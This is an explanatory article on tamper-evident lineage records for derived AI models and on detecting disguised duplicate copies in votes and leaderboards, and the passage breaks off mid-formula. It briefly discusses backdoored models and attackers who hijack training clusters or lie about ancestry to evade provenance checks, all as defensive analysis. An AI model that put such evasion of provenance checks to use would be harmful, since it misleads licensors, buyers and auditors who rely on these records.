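# Lineage ledgers for derived AI models and the detection of duplicate (sybil) derivatives

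## Derived models, their ancestry and the problem of disguised copies

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit the training data. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has the checkpoint and a description of the architecture (the fixed arrangement of calculations that use the weights) can run the model, change it or share it. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with a checkpoint that someone else has published. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), Wei, Kang and colleagues collected the records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, as of 3 February 2026. They found a usable statement of derivation for 750,495 of them, about 29%.

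A model made from existing models is a derivative, and the models it came from are its parents. Lineage is the graph of these relations. It is part of a model's provenance, which is the verifiable history of how its weights came to be. Someone can alter a lineage record later, or the record can be false from the start. Preventing later changes does not correct the record if a publisher entered "trained from scratch" for a copied model.

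### Five ways to derive a model

A small invented family covers the main cases. A company publishes a base model, A, and other developers build on it.

| Model | How its maker derived it | What passes to the child |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Two separate fine-tunes of A | Weights, slightly changed; most behaviour |
| M | Merge of 60% B and 40% C | A mixture of both parents' weights; a less predictable mixture of behaviour |
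| Q | Quantised copy of B | Weights, rounded; nearly all behaviour |
| R | Re-upload of B under another name | All weights and all behaviour |
| A student of B | Distillation | Some behaviour; no weights |

To fine-tune a model, a developer loads the parent's weights and continues training on new data, which changes each weight only a little. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, compared three fine-tunes of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with their parent, weight by weight, and found that the differences clustered closely around zero. The differences spread much more widely when they repeated the comparison with three models from the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which has almost the same architecture but a separate training history.

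A form of fine-tuning that needs less compute freezes the parent model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's file need not contain any of the parent's weights, but the adapter cannot work without them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, note that an adapter behaves unpredictably when loaded onto a different version of its parent.

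Merging needs no further training. Software combines the parents' weights position by position, usually as a weighted average. If one weight is 0.500 in A, 0.510 in B and 0.480 in C, the same weight in M is 0.6 × 0.510 + 0.4 × 0.480 = 0.498. More generally, if B = A + b and C = A + c, where b and c are the changes made by fine-tuning, then M = A + 0.6b + 0.4c. Averaging shrinks both changes but keeps all of A, so M is no further from A than the more distant of its two parents is.

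A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory. Suppose the maker of Q rounds each weight to the nearest sixteenth. B's 0.510 becomes 0.5, but so would A's 0.500 and C's 0.480. Coarse rounding can therefore erase the differences between a parent and its fine-tunes. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing weights, reports that at roughly four bits per weight and below, the tool cannot distinguish a quantised copy from a light fine-tune, although it still identifies the parent.

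In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student may differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and it receives none of the teacher's weights. For this reason, *modelDNA* calls distillation invisible to every method that compares weights.

Many derived models declare their ancestry. Wei and colleagues built a network from model metadata and counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantised copies and 14,455 merges. They had no separate category for distilled models or plain re-uploads, so the counts give little information about either.

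### Several parents for one child

In a tree, every model has at most one parent. Fine-tunes and quantised copies fit this structure. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) trace such a family from IBM's Granite 3.1, with one base model and 146 derivatives over five generations. The base has eighteen direct children, and only two of these have children of their own. They had to leave merges out of their analysis to work with trees, because a merged model has more than one parent.

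M does not fit in a tree because it has two parents, and two paths lead back from it to A. Published merges can have more than two parents. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists three for the Japanese-language model EvoLLM-JP-7B: shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002. The label "merge" also covers models that were not made by averaging weights. In Wei and colleagues' data, it links NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B to an image encoder from Google and a language model from Alibaba. These two parents do different jobs, and averaging their weights would make no sense.

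*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) describes lineage as a directed acyclic graph. Its edges run from parent to child, and no path returns to its starting point, since a model cannot descend from its own descendant. Each node is a model at one point in its training, so training it for another week creates a new node.

If a register has only one field for "parent", whoever enters M must leave out either B or C. Suppose the entry names only B. If C later turns out to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, a search for C's descendants will miss M.

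### What counts as descent

People who agree on the facts about two models can still disagree on whether one derives from the other. The networking company Cisco has proposed a standard, the Model Provenance Constitution, which bases provenance on the trained weights alone. It treats two models as related when a series of causal steps, each deriving one set of weights from another, links them, and as independent in every other case. Five conditions establish a link:

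- training that starts from an existing trained checkpoint;
- distillation from a teacher;
- a mechanical transformation, such as quantisation, merging or conversion to another file format;
- byte-for-byte identity;
- any sequence of these steps.

The standard also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as derivation. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2 (a tokenizer cuts text into the units that a model processes), but its makers trained it from scratch, so the two are independent. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, two sizes within one family, are also independent. Cisco argues that a looser rule would extend licence claims to every model with a common design and overwhelm auditors with false alarms.

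Cisco classes distillation as indirect descent, even though the definition is based on weights and the student receives none from the teacher. This is presumably because the student's weights would have turned out differently without the teacher. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which applies the definition to NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen models, states that formal distillation counts but that training on synthetic data (data generated by another model) currently does not count on its own.

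That boundary is hard to defend on causal grounds. Suppose a developer collects B's answers to a million questions and trains a new model on them. This fits Cesarano and Monperrus's description of distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher's outputs on a distillation dataset, but it is also training on synthetic data. The two descriptions differ mostly in the intention and paperwork behind them. Outsiders can see neither, so a publisher who prefers to declare no ancestor can call the work training on synthetic data.

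Still, Cisco's position has a serious argument behind it. If a few generated sentences in a training set were enough to make the model that wrote them a parent, lineage would connect many models that have little in common, and a licensor could do nothing with the result. Some threshold, such as deliberate imitation of one identifiable teacher, seems more sensible than either extreme, though it is far from obvious where to set it. Cisco lists synthetic-data pipelines among the developments that may require a revision.

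Other researchers define derivation differently. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it through "lighter customizations" of a parent, including fine-tuning, quantisation and changes of architecture. The list is open-ended and does not name distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), by contrast, treats the distillation of reasoning as a question of model lineage and tries to trace individual outputs to upstream models. One of its test cases is Deepseek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is named after two ancestors, its teacher (DeepSeek) and its base model (Qwen).

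The Constitution also specifies what evidence it accepts: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the checkpoints, or authoritative third-party analysis. When the evidence is ambiguous, it labels the pair independent, on the ground that a false accusation does immediate damage. Cisco's own detection software is less strict in one respect. According to Cisco's announcement, the software's first stage classifies two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, before it loads any weights. Under the Constitution, shared architecture does not establish a relationship. The two standards are consistent only if a match in the software is treated as a reason to investigate, and the documentation of Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* does warn that the kit's results are not absolute proof.

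### Who relies on ancestry

Licensors need to know whether their terms apply to a model that no longer carries their name. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift from restrictive to permissive as model families grow, and sometimes depart from the upstream model's terms.

Tracing an inherited defect means working in the other direction, from a source to everything derived from it. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing, where feasible, the models trained on the data. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that no software connected the dataset to its derivatives, so nobody could list them all.

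Buyers want to know whether a model sold as original is a modified copy that carries another model's flaws and licence conditions. Regulators ask for documentation of how a system was developed. Chang and colleagues add that policy debates often use the publisher's country as a proxy for a model's origin, though it captures only part of that origin.

Leaderboards that aggregate ratings, networks that pay each participating model and panels of models that decide by majority need to know how their entries are related, because they count each model separately. Cisco's default of treating an unclear pair as independent protects publishers from false accusations, but it serves these systems badly because it lets a disguised copy count as a separate model when the evidence is unclear.

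### Sybil attacks and sybil forks

The corresponding trick in computer networks is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined peer-to-peer systems, which protect against faulty machines by giving the same task to several machines. Douceur distinguished an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the name under which it appears to others. In the attack, one entity forges many identities, so a system that assigns a task to three apparently separate machines may be assigning it to the same machine three times.

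Douceur showed that a system without a trusted authority can do little to stop one entity from posing as many. The only direct test of whether identities are distinct is to demand work that a single entity could not perform. Even then, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. The system must also test all identities simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can reuse the same resources to pass the test for any number of identities. Vouching also fails, because if q accepted members suffice to admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls q identities can admit as many more as he likes.

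If each faulty entity can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities. If φ is one third and g is ten, that fraction falls to one thirtieth.

A fork is a copy of a model or agent that exists and changes separately from then on. A sybil fork is one of several copies or slight variants that somebody presents as independent to gain votes, ratings, rewards or quota. The term is rare, and "clones", "duplicates" and "false names" are more common in the literature. R becomes a sybil fork when its uploader enters it beside B as a separate contestant. If the uploader labelled it honestly, R would be an ordinary mirror copy.

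Douceur's remedy, an authority that certifies identities, only partly works for derived models. The authority can confirm that two accounts belong to different people, but both people may be running B, in which case their two votes repeat one model's judgement. Tests of computing resources also miss this, since each owner can supply the computing power for his own copy, so detecting duplicates requires examining the models.

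### What a hash can and cannot catch

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Identical files always have the same hash, any alteration produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files that share a hash. Wang and colleagues describe how Hugging Face compares content hashes to detect re-uploaded files.

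Hash checks have revealed real copies. Researchers use Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from many stages of training, to study how abilities develop. The study *Lagged Coupling* (2026) required the hashes of all checkpoints within one lineage to differ from step to step. Pythia-2.8B failed this check, and its files labelled "standard" had the same weights as a sister model's files at the same training steps. The paper treats this as corruption of the archive and does not suggest deceit, but hashes can be used to detect identical weights whatever the cause.

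Unlike a hash alone, a digital signature identifies who signed a file. The signer computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The download page of Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* provides a 64-character hash for each file and a signed attestation that ties the hash to a named release process in Cisco's code repository. A user can confirm that the file came from that process and has not changed since, but not that the software works as described.

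In the invented family, B and R have the same hash, so comparing hashes exposes R even under a different name. If the uploader changes a single weight by the smallest step the file format allows, R behaves the same for practical purposes, but its hash no longer matches. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports the same weakness for medical images, where a change in metadata or compression is enough to change the hash. M and Q never match B's hash, even when their makers disclose their origins.

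Closing this gap takes several kinds of evidence. A ledger of signed entries, which a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) can protect, shows whether anyone has altered what the uploader declared about R, but it doesn't help if the uploader declared nothing or lied. A hash can authenticate a file but not the process that produced it. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, even an honest repetition of the same training run produces different weights, so an inspector cannot check the declared step by retraining B from A and comparing hashes. A fingerprint, a measurement of weights or outputs that stays similar in derivatives and differs in unrelated models, can connect the altered R to B without any declaration. But because similarity is a matter of degree, a fingerprint can miss a copy or wrongly link two unrelated models (a false accusation).

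## How a lineage record is made tamper-evident

Developers can build a trustworthy record of a model's ancestry from existing software security tools. A manifest of hashes identifies the exact files in a model, and a signature ties the manifest to its publisher. Another signed statement names the model's parents and the process used to derive it from them. These records go into a public log whose structure exposes later changes. The invented family from the previous section (base model A, its fine-tunes B and C, and their merge M) is small enough to work through by hand.

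### Signing the files

B is probably several files, since large models come as multiple weight files with a configuration file and a tokenizer. Swapping the tokenizer alone would change how the model behaves. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for signing all the files together, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signer's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. According to the documentation of the reference library, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the user's software verifies the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list.

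Hashing a large model takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. The paper's software hashes models on the graphics processor and runs up to 269 times as fast as the paper's baseline on an ordinary processor. It can also hash each layer separately, which is useful for tracing lineage. If B's maker had frozen half of A's layers during fine-tuning, the hashes of those layers would match A's, even though the hashes of the complete models differ.

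The owner of an ordinary signing key has to keep it secret for years and replace it if it leaks. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, replaces this long-lived key with a login. B's maker signs in through an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that binds a fresh key to that account. Google, which helped develop the model-signing library, recommends this method as the default. According to Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!*, the project's signing tool uses it whenever the user supplies no key. Someone who checks B two years later needs evidence that it was signed while the certificate was valid, which a signed timestamp provides.

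A valid signature is of little use to a user who doesn't know whose signature to expect. The OMS verification command therefore asks for the expected identity and the service that confirms it. How the user learns that identity is a separate problem. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, complains that newer signing tools handle the distribution of public keys worse than PGP, a much older system, because their designers have given up on the problem. With Sigstore, the user needs to know the signer's account instead of a key, but still has to get it from a reliable source.

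HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the specification, reports that two large model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it.

### Naming the parents

An OMS signature shows which files a publisher released, but not where those files came from. The format reserves a section for annotations. Maruseac and colleagues give examples of details that may go there later, including training data, model version and hardware, but not parent models.

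Ancestry therefore needs a separate attestation, usually in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed claims about the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a subject (one or more files with their hashes) and a predicate (the claim about them). In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal to the model-signing project, ralphbean points out that in-toto attestations can hold the model signature, an inventory of components and a provenance record in the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which describes how software was built. In a companion proposal, ralphbean makes the model's overall hash the subject of every attestation, so that the attestations can follow the model from the training cluster to Hugging Face and on to a company's own servers. *signing ml artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes signed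 provenance attestations as an aim for future releases of the model-signing library.

An entry for M could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of M's manifest |
| Parent | Hash of B's manifest; hash of B's entry; role: averaged, share 0.6 |
| Parent | Hash of C's manifest; hash of C's entry; role: averaged, share 0.4 |
| Process | Weighted average; name and version of the merging software |
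| Signature | Identity of M's maker |

M's entry identifies B's files by hash because B's owner could later put different weights under the same Hugging Face title. It also includes the hash of B's entry, because two people might log conflicting accounts of B's origin, and M's entry should record which one M's maker relied on. Using entry hashes enforces the rule that no model descends from itself, since nobody can include the hash of an entry that does not exist yet.

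### Four entries in a hash tree

Signatures do not protect the collection of entries. Its host could delete C's entry, or C's maker could sign a more flattering version and ask the host to replace the original with it. A Merkle tree makes such changes detectable.

Suppose the log contains entries for A, B, C and M, in that order. Write H(C) for the hash of C's entry and H(x, y) for the hash of two hashes joined end to end. The log's software hashes each entry and then combines neighbouring hashes until only one, the root, is left:

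```
              root = H(AB, CM)
              /              \
   AB = H(H(A), H(B))   CM = H(H(C), H(M))
      /        \            /        \
    H(A)      H(B)        H(C)      H(M)
```

With the common hash function SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long regardless of the number of entries. The operator signs the root and the entry count together, and readers keep a copy.

A buyer of C who has its entry and the signed root can check that the entry is in the log. The operator sends him an inclusion proof, which consists of C's position and two hashes, H(M) and AB. He hashes C's entry, combines the result with H(M) to get CM, combines AB with CM, and compares the final hash with the root. He doesn't need to see the other three entries, and the operator cannot feasibly fake the proof, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

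A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by adding entries at the end. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log held three entries, A, B and C. C had no neighbour then, so the root was H(AB, H(C)). After M is added, the operator sends the auditor AB, H(C) and H(M). The auditor recomputes the old root from AB and H(C) and checks it against the saved copy, then recomputes the new root from all three values and checks it against the log's current root. If both match, the entries for A, B and C are unchanged and in the same order, and M came after them.

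Now suppose C's maker regrets naming A as the parent, and the operator agrees to substitute an entry C′ that reads "trained from scratch". The operator needs one value that works in both of the auditor's calculations. The proof fails because H(C) gives only the old root and H(C′) gives only the new one.

Each additional level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold. A log of 2.9 million entries, somewhat more than the number of models on Hugging Face in February 2026, needs 22 levels, because 21 levels hold only about 2.1 million entries (2²¹) and 22 hold about 4.2 million (2²²). An inclusion proof then contains about 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, and a consistency proof contains at most one more hash.

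Google runs a log of this kind for the Go programming language. It records the name, version and hash of published code modules. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an attacker who releases a malicious version cannot hide the corresponding entry. Valsorda writes that clients of the newer logs check the inclusion proof itself, whereas software using Certificate Transparency, the older system of logs for website certificates, accepts a log's signed promise to include an entry.

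Sigstore's public log, Rekor, is the obvious place for entries about models, but its second version is not ideal for lineage. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the log returns an inclusion proof on upload and does not store attestations, so publishers must keep both with the model. If every copy of M's attestation disappeared, the log would still prove that M's maker had signed something, but nobody could recover the names of M's parents from the log. Sigstore has also removed the search index and plans to replace it with a separate service, so finding every descendant of C requires reading the whole log and having all the attestations. Sigstore periodically opens a new log and freezes the old one. If B's entry is in one log and M's is in the next, the hash of B's entry inside M's still proves that B's came first. For two unrelated models in different logs, the order of the entries depends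 on timestamps.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can defeat all of these checks by keeping two trees, one containing C's true entry and the other containing C′. The operator shows the first tree to the auditor and the second to C's buyers, which is called a split view. Each tree has a validly signed root and valid inclusion proofs, and each can grow for years with valid consistency proofs. Readers can detect the split view only by comparing the roots they were shown.

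Independent parties called witnesses make the comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it approved. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requires a consistency proof from the old one and co-signs only if the proof succeeds. An honest witness that has approved the tree with C will never approve the tree with C′. Readers accept a root only if it has enough co-signatures.

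The number of co-signatures needed to prevent a split view depends on how many witnesses there are and how many may be dishonest. Suppose all readers use the same n witnesses and require k co-signatures. If two conflicting roots each have k co-signatures, at least 2k − n witnesses have signed both. Honest witnesses never sign conflicting roots, so a split view is impossible if 2k − n is greater than the number of dishonest witnesses. With five witnesses and four required co-signatures, readers are safe against two dishonest witnesses but not three. This strict threshold also means that readers can't accept new entries if two witnesses go offline.

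Sigsum, a log designed around witnesses, assumes an attacker who controls the signer's secret key, the log and a few of the witnesses. The attacker can publish a false entry in the signer's name, but cannot get users to accept it and also hide it from a signer who runs a monitor, a program that reads every new entry and reports those signed with the signer's key. A witness checks only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries, so it does not need to read them. Reading them would reveal little, since each contains only a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature.

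A public log exposes split views only if someone compares what different readers see, so Google goes too far in claiming, in its announcement of the model-signing library, that the log rules them out. When Sigstore released the second version of Rekor, with a log in service from October 2025, it said it would add built-in witnessing soon. In its notes for developers, Sigstore expects co-signatures to add a few seconds to an upload, on top of the roughly two seconds between new roots. Josefsson does not consider reliance on one central Rekor log a major problem, given monitors and witnesses. His argument is sound once enough independent parties monitor and witness the log.

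The mathematics also depends on software applying it correctly. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes a flaw in Sigstore's signing tool. An attacker could craft a signature file that passed verification with a genuine log entry for something else. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a Sigstore library that counted confirmations per entry instead of per log. If a user required confirmation from several logs, one compromised log could supply all of them. Either flaw could cause a user who followed the correct procedure to accept a worthless proof. The developers have fixed both.

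### Would a blockchain do better?

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, in which each block contains the hash of the previous block. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, software that uses a blockchain to protect records of how a training run used each data sample. FG-Trac arranges the records in a Merkle tree and periodically writes the root to the blockchain. Each write adds a constant amount of data to the chain, while the records stored elsewhere grow in proportion to the number of events. To check a record, a user recomputes the root from the record and its proof and compares it with the root on the chain.

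Chen and colleagues compare the chain to a public notary, because not even the developer can overwrite a root without leaving a trace. The best argument for a blockchain is that it needs neither a log operator nor an agreed list of witnesses. Its participants follow a common rule for choosing one history, so an attacker who wants to show different users different histories must overpower the network or cut the victim off from it. This gives companies that distrust one another a shared order of events. An open chain also makes it difficult for anyone to keep a rival's entry out, whereas a log operator can refuse it.

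Supporters of witnessed logs can answer that witnesses provide most of this protection with less overhead. A witness stores one root per log and checks a short proof, and readers get a new root within seconds. A public chain typically charges for each transaction, which encourages developers to commit in batches. Until FG-Trac writes the next root, the developer can rewrite the current batch. A series of roots on a chain also does not prove that each tree extends the last, so somebody still has to check consistency. Readers must still trust that whoever controls most of the network's computing power or stake is honest, and those who look up the chain through a commercial service must trust that service too.

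The two ledgers offer similar privacy, since either can publish only hashes. A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess that input, so a company that lists a confidential parent model by its hash conceals it from strangers but not from anyone who has the same weights. Login-based signing also leaves the signer's account permanently in a public record, which an anonymous key would avoid.

A witnessed log seems the better default for model lineage, because the most damaging entries are those that were false from the start, and a blockchain is no better at stopping them. A blockchain has a stronger case where participants would not accept any operator, as in an open network of anonymous model owners. The two can also be combined, with the chain storing only the proofs and signatures and ordinary storage holding most of the data.

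### Atlas

The designs so far rely on the publisher to write the attestation. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a project of Intel's research laboratory, moves this task into the system that does the training. Suppose B's maker fine-tunes A on rented computers. An attestation client, a program that runs beside the training software, hashes A and the new dataset and sends the hashes to a verification service, which compares them with the known good ones. The fine-tuning then runs inside trusted hardware, which isolates the computation and can attest to the code it runs. At the end, the client signs a record of the inputs, process and output with a key that the hardware generated.

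This record includes the hash of the attestation for every input that passed the check. B's attestation therefore contains the hash of A's, and a verifier can follow the chain back as far as their policy requires. The attestations go into a modified version of Rekor that rejects improperly signed ones. Atlas can give each pipeline its own Merkle tree and embed the root of the upstream tree in the root of the next. Any change to A's records would then change the root of B's tree too, and a verifier does not have to search one large tree. M would need the roots of two upstream trees, but Spoczynski and colleagues describe chaining for only one predecessor and leave combining several models to future work.

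Atlas treats the computing provider, the model hub and the publisher as possible attackers who may collude. It trusts the verifiers, the model's users and the service that runs the log. Sigsum's designers, by contrast, assume that the log is hostile. A deployment of Atlas would need witnesses to protect against a hostile log as well.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried their prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One took BERT, an older language model, from pretrained checkpoint to deployment. The other ran on Intel Xeon processors and fine-tuned BGE rerankers (models that sort search results by relevance) built on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. The security measures added less than 8% overhead to training in all tests, mostly from generating manifests. Verification time rose linearly with model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half.

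These results suggest little more than that the record-keeping is practical for small models. Spoczynski and colleagues call the measurements preliminary and do not break them down by model. They argue that the design is secure but did not test it with attacks. Support for attestation on graphics processors was incomplete, and they had yet to extend the design to training spread across many machines, which is how developers build large models. They also expect the log to reveal undeclared dependencies, but it can do so only for steps inside the monitored pipeline. If a publisher changed one weight of B outside the pipeline and brought the file in as a starting point, the client would record the hash of an unknown file, and nothing in the record would connect it to B.

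Atlas is typical of the field in this respect. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms for responsible AI in working systems, including provenance records. Many of the studies propose architectures or prototypes, but fewer test them under realistic production conditions.

### Several parents, corrections and revocations

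Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing attestation frameworks, including in-toto and SLSA, cannot represent the ancestry of AI models. The frameworks were developed for software builds, which turn declared source files into a program by a repeatable process. A merged model has several parents, a distilled model depends on a dataset as well as its teacher, and training is not repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus also want lineage to include policy decisions, such as which of several candidates the developer released and the test score that determined the choice.

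Their claim is too sweeping about the container, because an in-toto statement can carry different kinds of predicate, and anyone can define one with a list of parents like the one in M's entry above. But there is no agreed vocabulary for describing each input's role. A bare list of inputs for a distilled model might contain a teacher, a base model, a dataset and a tokenizer, and a program reading it cannot tell which of them passed on weights and which passed on behaviour. If each publisher invents its own labels, nobody can search for descendants across companies. Cesarano and Monperrus note that there is also no agreed protocol for what each company should attest, in how much detail and to whom, and that companies have commercial and legal reasons to stay vague.

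The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, which first spread in photography and journalism, goes further in recording multiple parents. Its signed records list "ingredients". C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires two for a fine-tuned model, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each intermediate checkpoint can also have its own record listing the previous checkpoint and the training data, so later releases can be traced to a shared ancestor.

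Adapters are harder to describe because they do not work without their base model. C2PA allows two descriptions of a model that runs with an adapter. The first treats the pair as one fine-tuned model with the base among its ingredients, which is compact but assumes that the reader knows how adapters work. The second treats the adapter and the base as two models that produce the output together, which is clearer but lists the base twice. C2PA does not yet offer guidance on representing such ensembles.

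Nobody can edit an append-only log, so correcting a mistake requires its own kind of entry. Suppose M's maker finds that the true shares were 0.7 and 0.3. He signs a fifth entry, E, which contains the hash of M's entry, the corrected shares and the reason for the correction. The new root is the hash of the old root and H(E) joined together, so a reader who saved the old root needs only H(E) to confirm that the four earlier entries are intact. Readers can still see the mistake and the date it was corrected.

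Revocation works the same way. If C turns out to contain a backdoor, its maker adds an entry that withdraws C, and anyone who traces M's parents should then treat M with suspicion. But the old inclusion proof for C remains valid forever. A buyer who receives C with that proof cannot tell whether C was later revoked, because an ordinary Merkle tree has no short proof that an entry is absent. Either the buyer consults a monitor that has read the entire log, or the log needs an additional index that can prove each model's latest status.

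The ledger also needs a rule about who may correct or revoke an entry. The original signer is the natural choice, but a thief with the signer's key could then revoke the entries of genuine models. If the signer can date the theft, readers can use the order of the log to separate the earlier entries, which remain credible, from the later ones, which do not. Other people can record objections as separate signed entries, but readers would then have to judge between two contradictory statements.

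### False entries and missing entries

If the verification software is trustworthy and there are enough witnesses, the proofs show that nobody has silently changed an entry and in what order entries arrived. The signatures show which key or account signed each one. An entry can still be false. If someone records R, the disguised copy of B, as "trained from scratch", the log preserves that false claim. Automated attestation doesn't remove the problem, because users must then trust whoever attests to the file instead of the file alone. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor and a valid chain of attestations.

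The order of entries is also easy to misread. An entry proves that its signer had the hash at that time, not that the signer made the model. If R's uploader logs R before B's maker logs B, a careless reader might take B for the copy.

The proofs also don't show that the log is complete, because a model that nobody entered leaves no trace in it. Users can push publishers to log their models by refusing any model without an inclusion proof. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes how Sigstore applies the same principle to signatures, entering every login-based signature in the log so that nobody can produce one and then hide it. Refusing unlogged models works only among users who insist on the proof, and a publisher who logs a model can still lie about its parents.

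A false entry is still useful evidence if someone later finds B's weights inside R, because the signer cannot easily deny having made the entry or change their account. But the log does not stop one person from opening ten accounts and entering ten slightly altered copies of B, each with its own signature and valid proof but no declared parent.

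## What theory says about counting copies only once

Suppose a panel of five models votes on whether a contract is valid. Three are the fine-tune B, its quantised copy Q and its re-upload R, and all answer yes. The other two, X and Y, come from unrelated families and answer no. The raw count is 3 to 2 for yes. Counting one vote per lineage gives 2 to 1 for no, so entering B under three names reverses the result.

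One vote per lineage can also go wrong. Suppose five hospitals each fine-tune A on their own patients' records to predict whether a drug is dangerous. All five models predict that it is, and X and Y predict that it isn't. One vote per lineage again gives 2 to 1 for no, although the five yes votes draw on five separate groups of patients. Giving all fine-tunes of a popular base a single vote would discard many real differences of this kind. A good rule has to discount B, Q and R almost completely and the hospitals' models only in part.

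### What the answers alone cannot show

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that comparing models' answers, the easiest way to look for copies, cannot work in general. Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, and two models, each right with probability p, both answer yes. If the second model copies the first, its answer adds nothing, and the probability that yes is correct stays at p. If the two models err independently, the probability rises to p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

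For p = 0.7, these probabilities are 0.700 and about 0.845. The software that combines the answers receives "yes, yes" in both cases, so it must return the same number for both, and that number will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. In the contract vote, if all five models are right 70% of the time and err independently, three yes votes against two no votes make yes 70% likely, but yes is only 30% likely if the three yes votes repeat one model's judgement.

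Bara calls a new report an epistemic sybil if it adds no information about the truth beyond what the earlier reports provide. In symbols, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the truth, R is the set of earlier reports, Z is the new report, and I is the information Z carries about Θ once R is known. Because this definition doesn't depend on wording or ownership, it can include a thorough rewrite of an earlier report, and it excludes an identical answer from an independent model.

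The theorem applies to a single set of answers without any history. Over many questions, two independent models that are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of them, whereas exact copies always agree. A long record of answers can therefore reveal a copy, and Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of common ancestry. But agreement becomes weaker evidence as models improve, since two independent models with 99% accuracy agree about 98% of the time. An owner can also disguise a copy by adding a few random errors.

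Bara also tested a common defence, which groups reports with similar wording and counts each group once. Changing only the wording of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Quadrupling the number of independent sources changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. The defence can make two kinds of error, joining reports from different sources and separating reports from the same source. At every similarity threshold, at least one of the two error rates was 84.6% or higher. The test used artificial wording and only one grouping method, so it shows that such a defence can fail badly but not how often it does.

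A lineage record is valuable because it supplies information missing from the answers. If a trustworthy entry lists R as a copy of B, the software can use 0.700 as the right figure for their agreement. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that two models are independent. They may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages without sharing an ancestor, or a publisher may have concealed the link. Bara points out that giving more influence to independent sources also gives participants a reason to hide their ancestry, and leaves open how to make honest declarations worthwhile.

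### How much a related model adds

A model can be anywhere between a perfect copy of another model and fully independent of it. Bara describes this partial dependence with an example in which several readers estimate a number from the same document. The document's error has variance σ², and each reader adds a separate error with variance ν². The average of m readers then has error variance σ² + ν²/m. Adding readers reduces the second term but leaves the document's error unchanged.

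If any two reports have correlation ρ given the truth, m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

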